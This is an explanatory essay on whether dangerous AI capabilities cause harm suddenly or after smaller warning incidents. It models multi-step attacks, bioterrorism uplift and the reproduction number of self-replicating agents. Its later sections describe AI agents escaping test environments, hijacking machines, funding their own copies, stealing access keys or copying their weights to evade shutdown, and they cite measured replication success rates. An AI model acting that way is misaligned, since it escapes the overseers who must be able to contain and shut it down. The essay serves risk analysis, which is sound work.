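# Whether dangerous AI capabilities cause harm suddenly, without smaller incidents first

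## The question and the main answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release more capable models several times a year. Some of the models' new abilities are dangerous, such as giving real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon, or breaking into computers without human direction. Few researchers doubt that these abilities are growing, but researchers disagree about how the harm will grow. It may rise along with ability, so that governments can watch it and adjust, or a catastrophe may follow a long period of almost no harm, without smaller incidents first.

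As the best available AI becomes more capable, the yearly harm it causes could rise gradually, or it could stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. If harm rises gradually, a regulator sees a few AI-assisted break-ins or poisonings, then more of them and worse ones. She can investigate each, find out which safeguard failed, and change the rules before the next model arrives. If harm rises sharply after a long quiet period, her records stay clean year after year, just as they would if the technology were harmless, so she can't tell from them whether the current model is far from the sharp rise or just short of it.

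### Steep harm and missing precursors

The bend in the second graph is a *harm threshold*, the level of AI capability at which a given kind of harm goes from negligible to severe, if such a level exists. Nobody chooses this level, and possibly nobody knows where it is. A *policy threshold* is a capability level that developers or lawmakers choose in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards, and they can set it too high or too low. Developers estimate a model's capability level with *capability evaluations*, which test what it can do under controlled conditions.

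For weapons, the quantity to measure is *uplift*, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the best tools they would otherwise use. Uplift on one step may barely raise the chance of a successful attack, because an attack has many steps and any necessary step that is likely to fail limits the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If a would-be attacker has a one in fifty chance of growing a pathogen, perfect help with every other step still leaves at most a one in fifty chance of success. Such a step is called a *bottleneck stage*. An often proposed cause is the need for *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey.

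Other dangers, such as *autonomous replication*, need no human attacker. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing resources, uses them to run copies of itself and keeps the copies running without human help. The *reproduction number* (R) is the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one produces. Spread sustains itself only when R is above 1.

A *precursor incident* is a real-world event that happens before a feared catastrophe, is of the same kind but smaller, and is visible enough to learn from. A failed attack can qualify, but a laboratory demonstration or an attack that nobody notices does not.

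People who argue about sudden harm often conflate the claim that harm rises steeply at some level of capability with the claim that no precursor incident comes before the rise. Harm can rise steeply even after precursor incidents. A string of botched attacks, for example, causes almost no harm but still gives investigators a good idea of who is trying, and how. Harm can also rise gradually without a recognized warning, as when AI-assisted fraud grows a little every year and nobody traces it to AI. Evidence that harm rises steeply therefore does not settle whether there will be a warning.

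### How wide the rise is, and how big the steps are

The *transition width*, the range of capability over which harm goes from negligible to severe, connects the two claims. Capability reaches the public in steps, one model generation at a time. Whether any model falls within that range depends on how wide the range is compared with a step.

Suppose each generation of models adds 10 points on some scale of capability. If the transition is 30 points wide, about three successive models will fall inside it, each able to cause some harm but not the worst. If it is 5 points wide, one model may fall below the transition and the next above it, with a chance of one half for someone who has no idea where the transition lies. In general, if the transition has width *w* and each generation gains *g*, the expected number of models inside it is *w*/*g*, and when *w* is smaller than *g*, the chance of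 skipping it entirely is 1 − *w*/*g*. How suddenly harm appears therefore depends on the gain per generation as well as the width of the transition. Smaller steps between models make precursor incidents more likely, even if the danger itself stays the same.

Even if a model is capable enough to cause small harms but not large ones, a smaller incident comes first only if someone attempts an attack before a more dangerous model arrives. If the first model leads to an average of one small attack every five years, and its more dangerous successor arrives after six months, there is about a 90% chance that no attack happens before then. This matters most for rare crimes such as bioterrorism, which few people attempt.

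The arithmetic is a simplification. Real models have no single capability score, and their skills at programming and laboratory biology do not advance together, so anyone estimating a transition width has to do it separately for each danger.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: gradual adoption, except for attackers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and governments to manage it much as they managed those. This is the *normal-technology view*, named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity as a normal technology, so the term includes technologies with major effects.

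Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods can improve abruptly, but their effects on society depend on products and changes in how people work, which can take decades. Electricity had barely affected productivity figures nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their factories around it. Use and improvement also depend on each other. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of driving, failing and improving, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment, so they expect society to meet failures while they are still small. For example, they expect an AI system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor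 roles before anyone trusts it with a major one. *At a glance*, a list of their own essays, sums up one from May 2025 with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts."

In the debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asked Narayanan why he expected plenty of warning. He gave three reasons. First, he thinks progress will be continuous by default. Second, he thinks people can make it continuous by the way they organise research and measurement. Third, he thinks policy is hopeless without continuity, because asking for costly preparation against a danger that gives no sign is like asking people to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. The second reason depends on somebody doing the measuring. The third is about what governments can justify and gives no ground for believing that warnings will come. Narayanan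 also worried that if safety measures hold back every small version of a problem and then fail, they will fail all at once, and society will have built no "immune system" from milder cases.

Cotra objected that the first disaster needs only one fast user, and that criminals do not wait for regulators, though the most cautious hospital or law firm may determine when AI takes over the last job. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

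A year later Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the point about attackers, after the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that their framework seemed right about jobs but too relaxed about danger. Their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month, separates two arguments that readers had merged. Their forecast about jobs rests on slow adoption, but their position on misuse does not, because, in their words, "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". That position rests on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability) and on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm, whatever its source.

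Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed software odd inputs until it breaks, and they have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited from them more than attackers have. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, access to equipment, and tacit knowledge.

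The clarification is fair, since the 2025 essay had already placed the main defences against misuse outside the AI model. But many readers thought the view gave them a reason to expect harm from misuse to grow gradually, namely slow adoption, and that reason no longer applies. The balance between attackers and defenders can shift slowly or fast, and the two authors concede that it once shifted fast, when early internet worms and teenage hackers overwhelmed defences for a time and took down major shopping sites. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan says that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects, "both good and bad", over decades, but the written clarification is more careful about attacks.

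In their newest account, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss a series of cases that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments. They admit that they had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattack. But they are more confident than before that warnings will come first, and see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

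### Steady progress and sudden danger

Steady technical progress can still lead to a sudden jump in danger, because danger depends on whether a system is skilled enough to beat an opponent or finish a job. Its skill may rise by the same amount each year, yet it can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a short period, as happened when computers overtook chess grandmasters.

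Some catastrophes may also require several abilities at once, such as designing a virus, persuading people and escaping from a developer's servers. While one is missing, the others do limited damage but keep improving, so they are already well developed when the last one arrives. However, if the abilities appear one at a time, researchers can study each before the set is complete. That helps only if they know which abilities to look for and have some idea how to respond.

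Cotra worries that companies might use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, so that capability builds up inside them for a few years and then reaches outsiders in one large step. She asked Narayanan how he would respond if the first randomised trial on the question found that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he would rather tighten control over the materials than stop AI development. But he granted that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. They therefore disagree less about what to do after such a result than about whether it could come as a surprise.

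### MIRI: no warning from the systems that matter most

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, are concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe", but adds that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that a system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt and then let people switch it off. They also argue that danger does not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

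They do expect weaker systems to cause trouble, but they think people will draw the wrong lessons from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, companies might conclude that the real problem was bad users and that the remedy was better AI. Such an attack would be a precursor incident for later AI-assisted plagues, but hardly for an AI takeover, which is a different kind of event.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn much from a true precursor. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and fix it. When an AI model misbehaves, however, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Even a warning that everyone sees can change little. Yudkowsky and Soares note that research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing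 largely unchecked in August 2025, after a pandemic that may have started in a laboratory.

The strict claim follows largely from how it is defined. If a system can win, and can also tell when it would lose, there will be no failed attempts. Whether real systems will acquire the ability to win and the judgement to wait in an order that rules out earlier failed attempts is an empirical question. The claim concerns only AI systems that act against people, so it gives no reason to think that AI-assisted terrorism would come without smaller attacks first.

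### What each position predicts

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, failures should keep appearing first in systems not capable enough to do much damage, and institutions should respond before more capable ones arrive. A severe event not preceded by smaller ones of the same kind would be strong evidence against their view, as would a lasting shift of advantage to attackers in cybersecurity. Narayanan told Cotra that such a shift would persuade him there is a capability level at which to consider braking. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible, though not certain, that AI agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

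If steady progress can lead to sudden danger, the clearest evidence should come from controlled tests. The success rate on complete dangerous tasks should stay near zero for several model generations, then climb most of the way within one or two. A slow climb over many generations, accompanied by partly successful attempts in the real world, would be evidence against this view. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence either way, because we would expect it both if models were still below a threshold and if no threshold existed.

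The MIRI position is the hardest to test against incidents. It is consistent with few incidents, and also with many if weaker systems cause them. The strict claim would be contradicted if a highly capable AI seriously tried to take control and visibly failed. MIRI's prediction about human reactions is easier to check. In August 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described the response to the warning signs so far as a collective shrug. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called the public reaction to that summer's incidents fierce, even though the harm was small, and left open whether the companies would change their behaviour.

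## Why steady progress can produce a sudden jump in success

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so an attacker's chance of finishing is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. The result can stay close to zero for years while the chance of success at each step improves steadily, and then climb within a few generations of AI models. The same calculation can be used to work out when the climb would be too fast for anyone to learn from the early cases.

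### Small errors over many steps

If a task has *n* necessary steps, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the chance of passing that step for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. If every step is equally hard, the product is *p*ⁿ. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) estimate a separate chance for each step in an AI model's instructions for making a weapon, then multiply these chances to estimate how often a person following the instructions would succeed. They assume that the person can't check the instructions and doesn't ask the model again, and they regard the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

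Suppose an AI agent attempts a break-in with 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack that researchers use to test such agents. The first generation of the agent gets each step wrong 20% of the time, and every new generation halves that error rate. People use it for ten attempts a year.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Successes a year from ten attempts | Average steps completed before the first error |
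|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.008 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.34 | 9 |
| 5% | 19% | 1.9 | 15 |
| 2.5% | 44% | 4.4 | 22 |
| 1.25% | 67% | 6.7 | 26 |

The first generation succeeds about once a century and the fifth succeeds several times a year, although the error rate fell by the same factor with each generation. The largest proportional gain is between the first and second generations, when the chance of success rises about fortyfold. Hardly anyone would notice, because the second generation still succeeds only once every three years.

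This rise is steep, but one new model would not normally cross all of it. To go from a 1% to a 50% chance of success, the agent's error rate has to fall from about 13% to about 2%, which takes a little under three halvings. If each generation halves the error rate, two or three models would fall inside the transition. To skip it, a single generation would have to cut the error rate to about a sixth of its previous level.

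Making the task longer does not make the rise in success much faster. When errors are rare, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. A task with ten times as many steps needs an error rate ten times lower, so the rise comes three or four generations later but still takes just under three halvings of the error rate. A long chain of steps can therefore explain why harm would stay near zero for a long time, but it can't by itself explain why harm would arrive without smaller or rarer cases first.

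Retries make an attack easier, and they can also concentrate the rise in success into fewer generations of AI agents. A real attacker who notices that a step has failed will often try it again. If the agent gets three independent tries at each step, it fails the step only when all three fail, so the step's error rate is the cube of the error rate for one try. If one generation halves the single-try error rate from 50% to 25%, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 1.4% to 60%.

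How much extra tries help depends on the kind of attack. To benefit from them, the attacker has to notice the failure, avoid being caught, and not repeat the mistake. A program that breaks into computers can often detect within seconds whether a command worked. A person growing something in a laboratory may learn only weeks later that an early step went wrong, and may not know which one. An AI agent that gets a network's layout wrong may also make the same mistake on each try, in which case the extra tries add almost nothing.

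### Bottleneck stages

The steps of an attack are rarely equally hard. Suppose one physical step has a 0.02 chance of success, and all the other steps together have a 0.9 chance. The whole attack then has a 0.018 chance of success. If the physical step's chance rises to 0.5, the whole attack's chance rises to 0.45, which is 25 times higher.

Most of that danger depended on progress made in the other stages before the physical stage became easier. If the other stages had still stood at 0.1, the same improvement would have raised the total from 0.002 to only 0.05. Help with the easier stages can therefore add to the danger even if it changes no outcomes at the time, because it remains available when the bottleneck stage becomes easier. A government that judged AI by completed attacks would see almost no sign of this danger during the years in which most stages became easy.

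But a bottleneck doesn't make the rise sudden. If the other stages stay the same, the overall chance of success grows in proportion to the chance of success at the bottleneck. If that chance takes ten years to go from 0.02 to 0.5, the danger also grows over ten years, and intermediate cases are possible throughout. A jump requires something that quickly removes the bottleneck, such as a commercial service that does the physical work for anyone who pays, or a way to bypass it. Neither has to come from a better AI model, so tests of AI models might not give warning of the jump.

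### The biological attack chain

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the chain model to biological attacks. They divide such an attack into six stages, which they call ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. An attacker has to pass every stage, an arrangement that engineers call an AND-gate. Acquisition and delivery, however, each offer more than one route, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. Engineers call this an OR-gate, and its chance of success is

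P(stage) = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₖ)

where each *r* is the chance that one route works. With three routes at 0.1 each, the stage has a chance of 0.27. Closing one route completely still leaves 0.19. An estimate that assumes a single route at each stage therefore makes the attack look harder than it is, and Anterola and colleagues treat such an estimate as a lower bound on the risk. The mathematics is not special to weapons. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) gives general equations for failures that need several independent events along any of several paths, and it relates them to models of cancer.

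Anterola and colleagues say that physical work and tacit knowledge are the main bottlenecks today, but they do not expect this to last, because laboratory automation and biological design software are making some of that work easier. They call the reassurance people take from these bottlenecks "a monitored, time-limited assumption". If several barriers fell together, the effects would multiply. An attacker with a 0.3 chance of success at each of six stages has less than one chance in a thousand of completing them all. Doubling the chance at each stage to 0.6 raises the overall chance to nearly one in twenty, 64 times as high.

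These numbers are illustrative, and better ones are hard to get. Researchers can check estimates for cyberattacks against data from real break-ins, which happen all the time. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat any probability assigned to a stage as structured expert opinion. They also leave open whether acquisition and delivery offer enough alternative routes for the OR-gates to matter much. The structure of the argument is better supported than any date or percentage derived from it.

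### Attackers of different skill

The calculations so far use the same chance of success for every attacker. Real attackers range from state laboratories to people with no training. A model that helps some of them cross the threshold may still leave others far below it.

Before AI chatbots were in wide use, *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modeled an attack as a chain of independent steps, with attackers who differ in power. An attacker must pass every step, and the chance of passing each one rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so a few attackers have a great deal and most have very little. In the model, when the chain is long, any attack that occurs is likely to come from a powerful attacker, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely culprits.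 If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on success.

When an attack takes fewer steps, a large group of weak attackers can quickly overtake a small group of strong ones. Suppose ten strong attackers pass each step 90% of the time, 10,000 weak attackers pass each step 10% of the time, and everyone tries once. If the attack has six steps, the strong group can expect about five successes and the weak group 0.01. If it has three steps, the strong group can expect about seven and the weak group ten. Halving the number of steps therefore raises the strong group's expected successes by a little over a third and the weak group's a thousandfold.

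AI can shorten a chain in this sense without removing any step, because a step that almost everyone passes barely lowers the overall chance of success. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) rely on this point in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They argue that a biological design tool can raise the chance of success by easing several steps, whereas other researchers had held that such tools add little danger unless they help along the whole chain. The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on whether a bottleneck remains among the other steps. Qureshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their mapping of one tool's abilities onto the chain rests on subjective judgement.

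Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes that such a bottleneck remains. He argues that by far the hardest step in developing a new biological agent is finding out how it would spread in the outside world. That depends mostly on people and their surroundings, so even with better biology or AI, no one could work it out without large and expensive real-world tests. Only well-funded programmes could run these tests, and intelligence services could look for programmes of that size. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it, but he bases this on general reasoning, not measurement. His argument also applies only to new agents, since he considers known ones less threatening because doctors and officials already understand them. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak attackers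 are the greater danger, but in their model this holds only when the chain is short.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI roughly estimates what share of people with different levels of training could make a virus in a laboratory. His estimates are 20% of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1% of 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 0.1% of 200 million others. With an AI system able to coach them in both laboratory work and planning, these rise to 40%, 11% and 1%, so the experts' share doubles while the other two grow roughly tenfold.

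On these assumptions, and with no further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The uncertainty is large: the upper end of the 1.0% estimate is about 13%. Even at 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that a decade passes without such an epidemic, so the sevenfold rise in risk would most likely not be visible in the record.

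Differences in skill make the rise more gradual, because the most skilled attackers succeed early and the others follow. In the 32-step break-in, for example, there might be five equally large groups of attackers, each making twice as many errors as the next most skilled. If errors halve with each generation, the average chance of success over six generations is 0.7%, 4.6%, 13%, 27%, 43% and 61%. Getting from 1% to 50% now takes about four generations, while a single group needed fewer than three.

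That gives society more time, although the early cases may not be smaller. If an attack either fails or kills thousands, the first success by a skilled attacker may be as deadly as any that follow. It would give warning of later attacks, but it would already be a catastrophe. Smaller incidents come first only if a partly successful attack does less harm, or if failed attacks attract attention.

AI may also reduce the differences between attackers. The more of the work an AI system does, the less the user's own skill matters, so different attackers' success rates rise at closer to the same time. When an AI agent acts without human help, the differences may almost disappear, since every copy of the same model tends to make the same errors.

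A higher chance of success can also lead more people to try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. AI could increase any of these. In the break-in example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% raises the number of successes a little under sixfold. If the higher chance of success also doubles the number of attempts, the number of successes rises about elevenfold. Righetti similarly assumes that science and engineering graduates become twice as likely to try once AI can coach them.

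Multiplying the average chances of passing each stage understates the danger when attackers differ in skill, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next. If half of all attackers pass each of two stages 90% of the time and the other half pass each 10% of the time, the average chance at each stage is 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.25 chance of passing both, but the true figure is 0.41. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this error by setting separate chances for each skill level and making each one conditional on success at the earlier stages.

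### When failed attempts give warning

In the early generations of the break-in example, nearly all of the ten attempts a year fail. If investigators noticed these failures, they would have many precursor incidents long before successes became common. Whether they notice a failed attempt depends mostly on how far the attacker got. At a 20% error rate, the average attempt ends after four steps.

Suppose investigators can detect an attempt once it has completed eight of the 32 steps. At a 20% error rate, they find about 1.7 failed attempts a year, while an attempt succeeds only once a century, so they have ample warning. If they can detect an attempt only after 24 steps, they find about one failure every 25 years at the same error rate. When the error rate falls to 10%, they find one about every two years, but an attempt now succeeds once every three years, so near misses and real attacks become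 common at almost the same time.

Much of the disagreement about precursors therefore concerns detection more than AI. A company that logs activity on its network may catch an intruder at an early step, but a person who plans a poisoning at home, gives up, and tells nobody leaves no trace. Early detection can also reduce the danger, since police who find a failed attempt may arrest the person before the next one. Partial progress is easier to detect in laboratory tests, because researchers can watch every step. In tests on the 32-step network attack, average progress rose over several models before any of them completed it.

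### How fast the swing was in chess

A favourite example of steady progress and a sudden result is computer chess. In one popular version, chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year, and grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against them in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. Elo is the standard rating scale in chess. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

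expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating lead. A player with an expected score of 90% leads by about 380 points, and one with an expected score of 10% trails by the same amount. Falling from 90% to 10% therefore takes a change of about 760 points, or some 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years at that pace, a grandmaster who started at 90% would still score about 34%. Either the programs improved faster than 50 points a year during that decade, or the fall to 10% took longer than ten years.

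Chess illustrates how steady gains in skill produce an S-shaped curve in results. Gaining 50 rating points a year on an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33 each year, and the expected score changes fastest when the players are evenly matched. But a transition lasting 15 years is a weak precedent for harm without warning. Grandmasters played computers often and in public, so everyone could follow the change through hundreds of mixed results. A rare and secret crime would provide far fewer results to follow. Faster progress would also leave less time for warning, since a system that gained 400 points a year on its opponents would complete the same transition in under two years.

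### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing measures

The same arithmetic was central to an earlier dispute among AI researchers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of large language models, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This suggested that new skills might appear without warning.

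Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model must get five digits right and has the same chance *p* for each, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵, which can rise abruptly while *p* improves smoothly. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. Later work found that scoring does not explain everything. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their average error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even on measures that give credit for small improvements.

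The 2023 result from Schaeffer and his colleagues supports the conclusion that an all-or-nothing score is a poor guide to a model's skill, because it hides progress such as the improvement from four steps to nine in the break-in example. People sometimes cite the result as a reason to expect no sudden dangers, but an all-or-nothing score can still be the right measure of harm. If a weapon works only when every part works, it can't harm anyone until the last 10% is finished. The smooth improvement they found under the jump makes the danger easier to forecast, but the danger still arrives just as suddenly.

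Some crimes cause harm even when they only partly succeed. An intruder who fails to take over a company's network may still have stolen its customer records, and a fraudster who persuades one victim in ten still makes money. For crimes like these, harm rises more in line with the average number of steps completed, so smaller incidents should come before larger ones. An all-or-nothing measure would make the rise in harm look more sudden than it is.

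Anterola and colleagues prefer full completion as the lowest trigger for stronger cyber safeguards, partly because the line between no completions and some is harder to dispute than any chosen percentage. They would require a fixed number of runs and report the statistical uncertainty, which is large. Two completions in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Zero completions is just as hard to interpret. An agent with a 10% error rate per step has about a 71% chance of failing all ten runs of a 32-step test, even though it would succeed about once every three years, on average, if it made ten real attempts a year. Evaluators who also counted completed steps would see the average rise from four to nine in one generation.

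## The point at which copying or infection sustains itself

If an AI agent breaks into a computer and does nothing further, twice as many break-ins do about twice as much harm. If it leaves a working copy of itself behind, that copy can break into other computers, and the total harm depends on whether new copies appear faster than people remove the old ones. As with contagious diseases, a small rise in the reproduction number, R, can mean that outbreaks no longer always die out.

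### Outbreaks below and above R = 1

The simplest model of spread is a *branching process*. Each copy, or each infected person, produces a random number of new ones, R on average, and then stops. The first copy produces R others on average, those produce R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first copy, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When R is above 1, this sum has no limit, but an outbreak can still die out by chance while it is small. It dies out only if every line of descent from the first copy does. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of dying out, *q*, is the smallest solution of

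*q* = e^(−R(1 − *q*))

| R | Average total from one start | Starts that produce no new copies | Chance of never dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 33% | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 22% | 58% |
| 2 | no limit | 14% | 80% |

If R rises slowly towards 1, outbreaks grow larger and can serve as precursor incidents. Investigators can also use their average size to estimate R. An average of five copies, for instance, suggests an R of about 0.8. But the average depends on a few large outbreaks. At R = 0.9, four starts in ten produce nothing and fewer than one in fifty reaches 100 copies, so investigators would need to find many outbreaks to see a trend.

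Most of the warning also comes late. Suppose R starts at 0.5 and each new AI model raises it by 10%. Over the first five models, the average outbreak size grows only from 2 copies to 5. It reaches 9 with the sixth model and 39 with the seventh, and the eighth raises R above 1. If a single new model instead raises R from 0.5 to 1.5, investigators would have seen only scattered, tiny outbreaks before the first outbreak with a 58% chance of growing indefinitely.

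Some starts fail even above the threshold. At R = 1.5, 42% die out, after fewer than three copies on average. Failures are more common when copies differ widely in how much they spread. If one copy in ten produces 15 new ones and the rest produce none, R is again 1.5, but 94% of starts die out. With luck, a defender could learn from several failed starts before one succeeds. But if starts are frequent, one is likely to succeed soon. Even at R = 1.1 in the Poisson model, ten separate starts have an 86% chance of producing at least one outbreak that never dies out.

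### Income, weights and shutdown

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, named rogue replication as a distinct threat in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the category as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. R depends on both, because an agent can make more copies if it acquires resources faster or evades shutdown for longer. An earlier paper from the team that became METR, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), had already listed making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, among the abilities such an agent would need.

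Some agents might pay their own way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes one that receives payments into its own cryptocurrency wallet and spends them on running its model, computing, storage and transaction fees. Once its savings exceed a replication budget, it rents another machine and starts a copy there. If the copies pool their earnings,

R = (daily income − daily running cost) × average days before shutdown / cost of starting a copy

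If a copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and lasts ten days on average, it makes an average profit of $100 over its lifetime. If starting another copy costs $200, R is 0.5. With a better model that earns $80 a day, R is 1.5. R triples when income rises by a third because running costs used up most of the original income. A fall in the price of computing from $50 to $30 a day would have the same effect without a better model. R is lower if copies save separately instead of pooling their money, because a copy shut down before it has saved $200 starts no new copies. If the risk of shutdown is the same every day, R would then be about 0.16 before the improvement and 1.06 after it.

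So a business with thin margins can go from losing money to sustaining itself after a modest improvement. AI agents may not be able to earn anything like these sums, though. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could rent computing and handle cryptocurrency, and sometimes talked simulated people into giving them money, but completely failed the institute's identity check. Those models are now more than a year old, and a human accomplice could pass the identity check for an AI agent.

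An agent that hijacks computers avoids most of these costs. Its R is roughly the number of machines it can attack before shutdown multiplied by its chance of success on each. Air and colleagues, using deliberately vulnerable targets, measured success rates of 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6. With two attempts per copy, R would be 0.12, 0.32 and 1.62. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which took about three months, would have skipped the whole range in which outbreaks grow from small to large.

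But the Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. A model can run only on a machine that has its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls. Qwen would have had to carry out the next attack, and it succeeded in only 19% of its attempts. With two attempts per copy, R after the first step would be 0.38. Whether an outbreak grows therefore depends on the abilities of the copies, even when a very capable agent starts it.

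*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists two ways around this limit. An agent could copy its own weights off the developer's servers, or steal access keys and run more agents on those servers. Stolen keys are the weaker basis for a lasting population, because the developer can revoke them. Nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model, so R for open-weight models probably matters most for long-term survival, even when the best closed models are more capable.

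Copying a large model is also easy to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that the agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it took over a machine. He expects even moderate monitoring to make the results far less alarming. Smaller models are easier to hide. One with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up only 4 gigabytes. But smaller models are also less capable, so an agent that uses one may be worse at spreading.

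METR later studied AI agents inside AI companies, where an agent may already have access to computing power. Wiblin discusses its 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments there. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a secondhand summary of METR's report, the agents could not have made those deployments very robust against active attempts to shut them down. In terms of R, the agents could make a first copy, but it would probably not last long.

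### When a larger group spreads better

The branching process assumes that each copy acts alone. Crawley and Tanaka instead model agents that cooperate, so that a larger group is better at breaking into computers. In their model, the population grows when R = κ*p*/μ is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost over the same period.

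In the main example, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success but needs 20% to replace its losses, so R is 0.5. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4% in relative terms, but R still reaches 1 at about 463 agents and about 1.4 at 10,000. Ecologists say that a population with such a minimum viable size has a strong Allee effect.

If the model is right, small outbreaks could be falsely reassuring. A dozen escaped agents would dwindle every time, and a laboratory that tested groups of 16 would find no growth, yet a large group of agents running the same model could sustain itself. R would jump because a company decided to run more agents, even without a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of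 at most 16.

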